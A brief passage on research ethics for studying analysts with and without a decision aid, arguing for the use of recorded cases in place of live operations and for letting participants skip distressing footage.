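Researchers can use recorded cases to compare analysts with and without an aid, since nobody acts on the analysts' decisions. Taking a useful aid away during real operations just to create a comparison group would be wrong, because the extra mistakes could kill people. Recorded cases may show people dying or about to die, so participants should be able to skip them without giving a reason.
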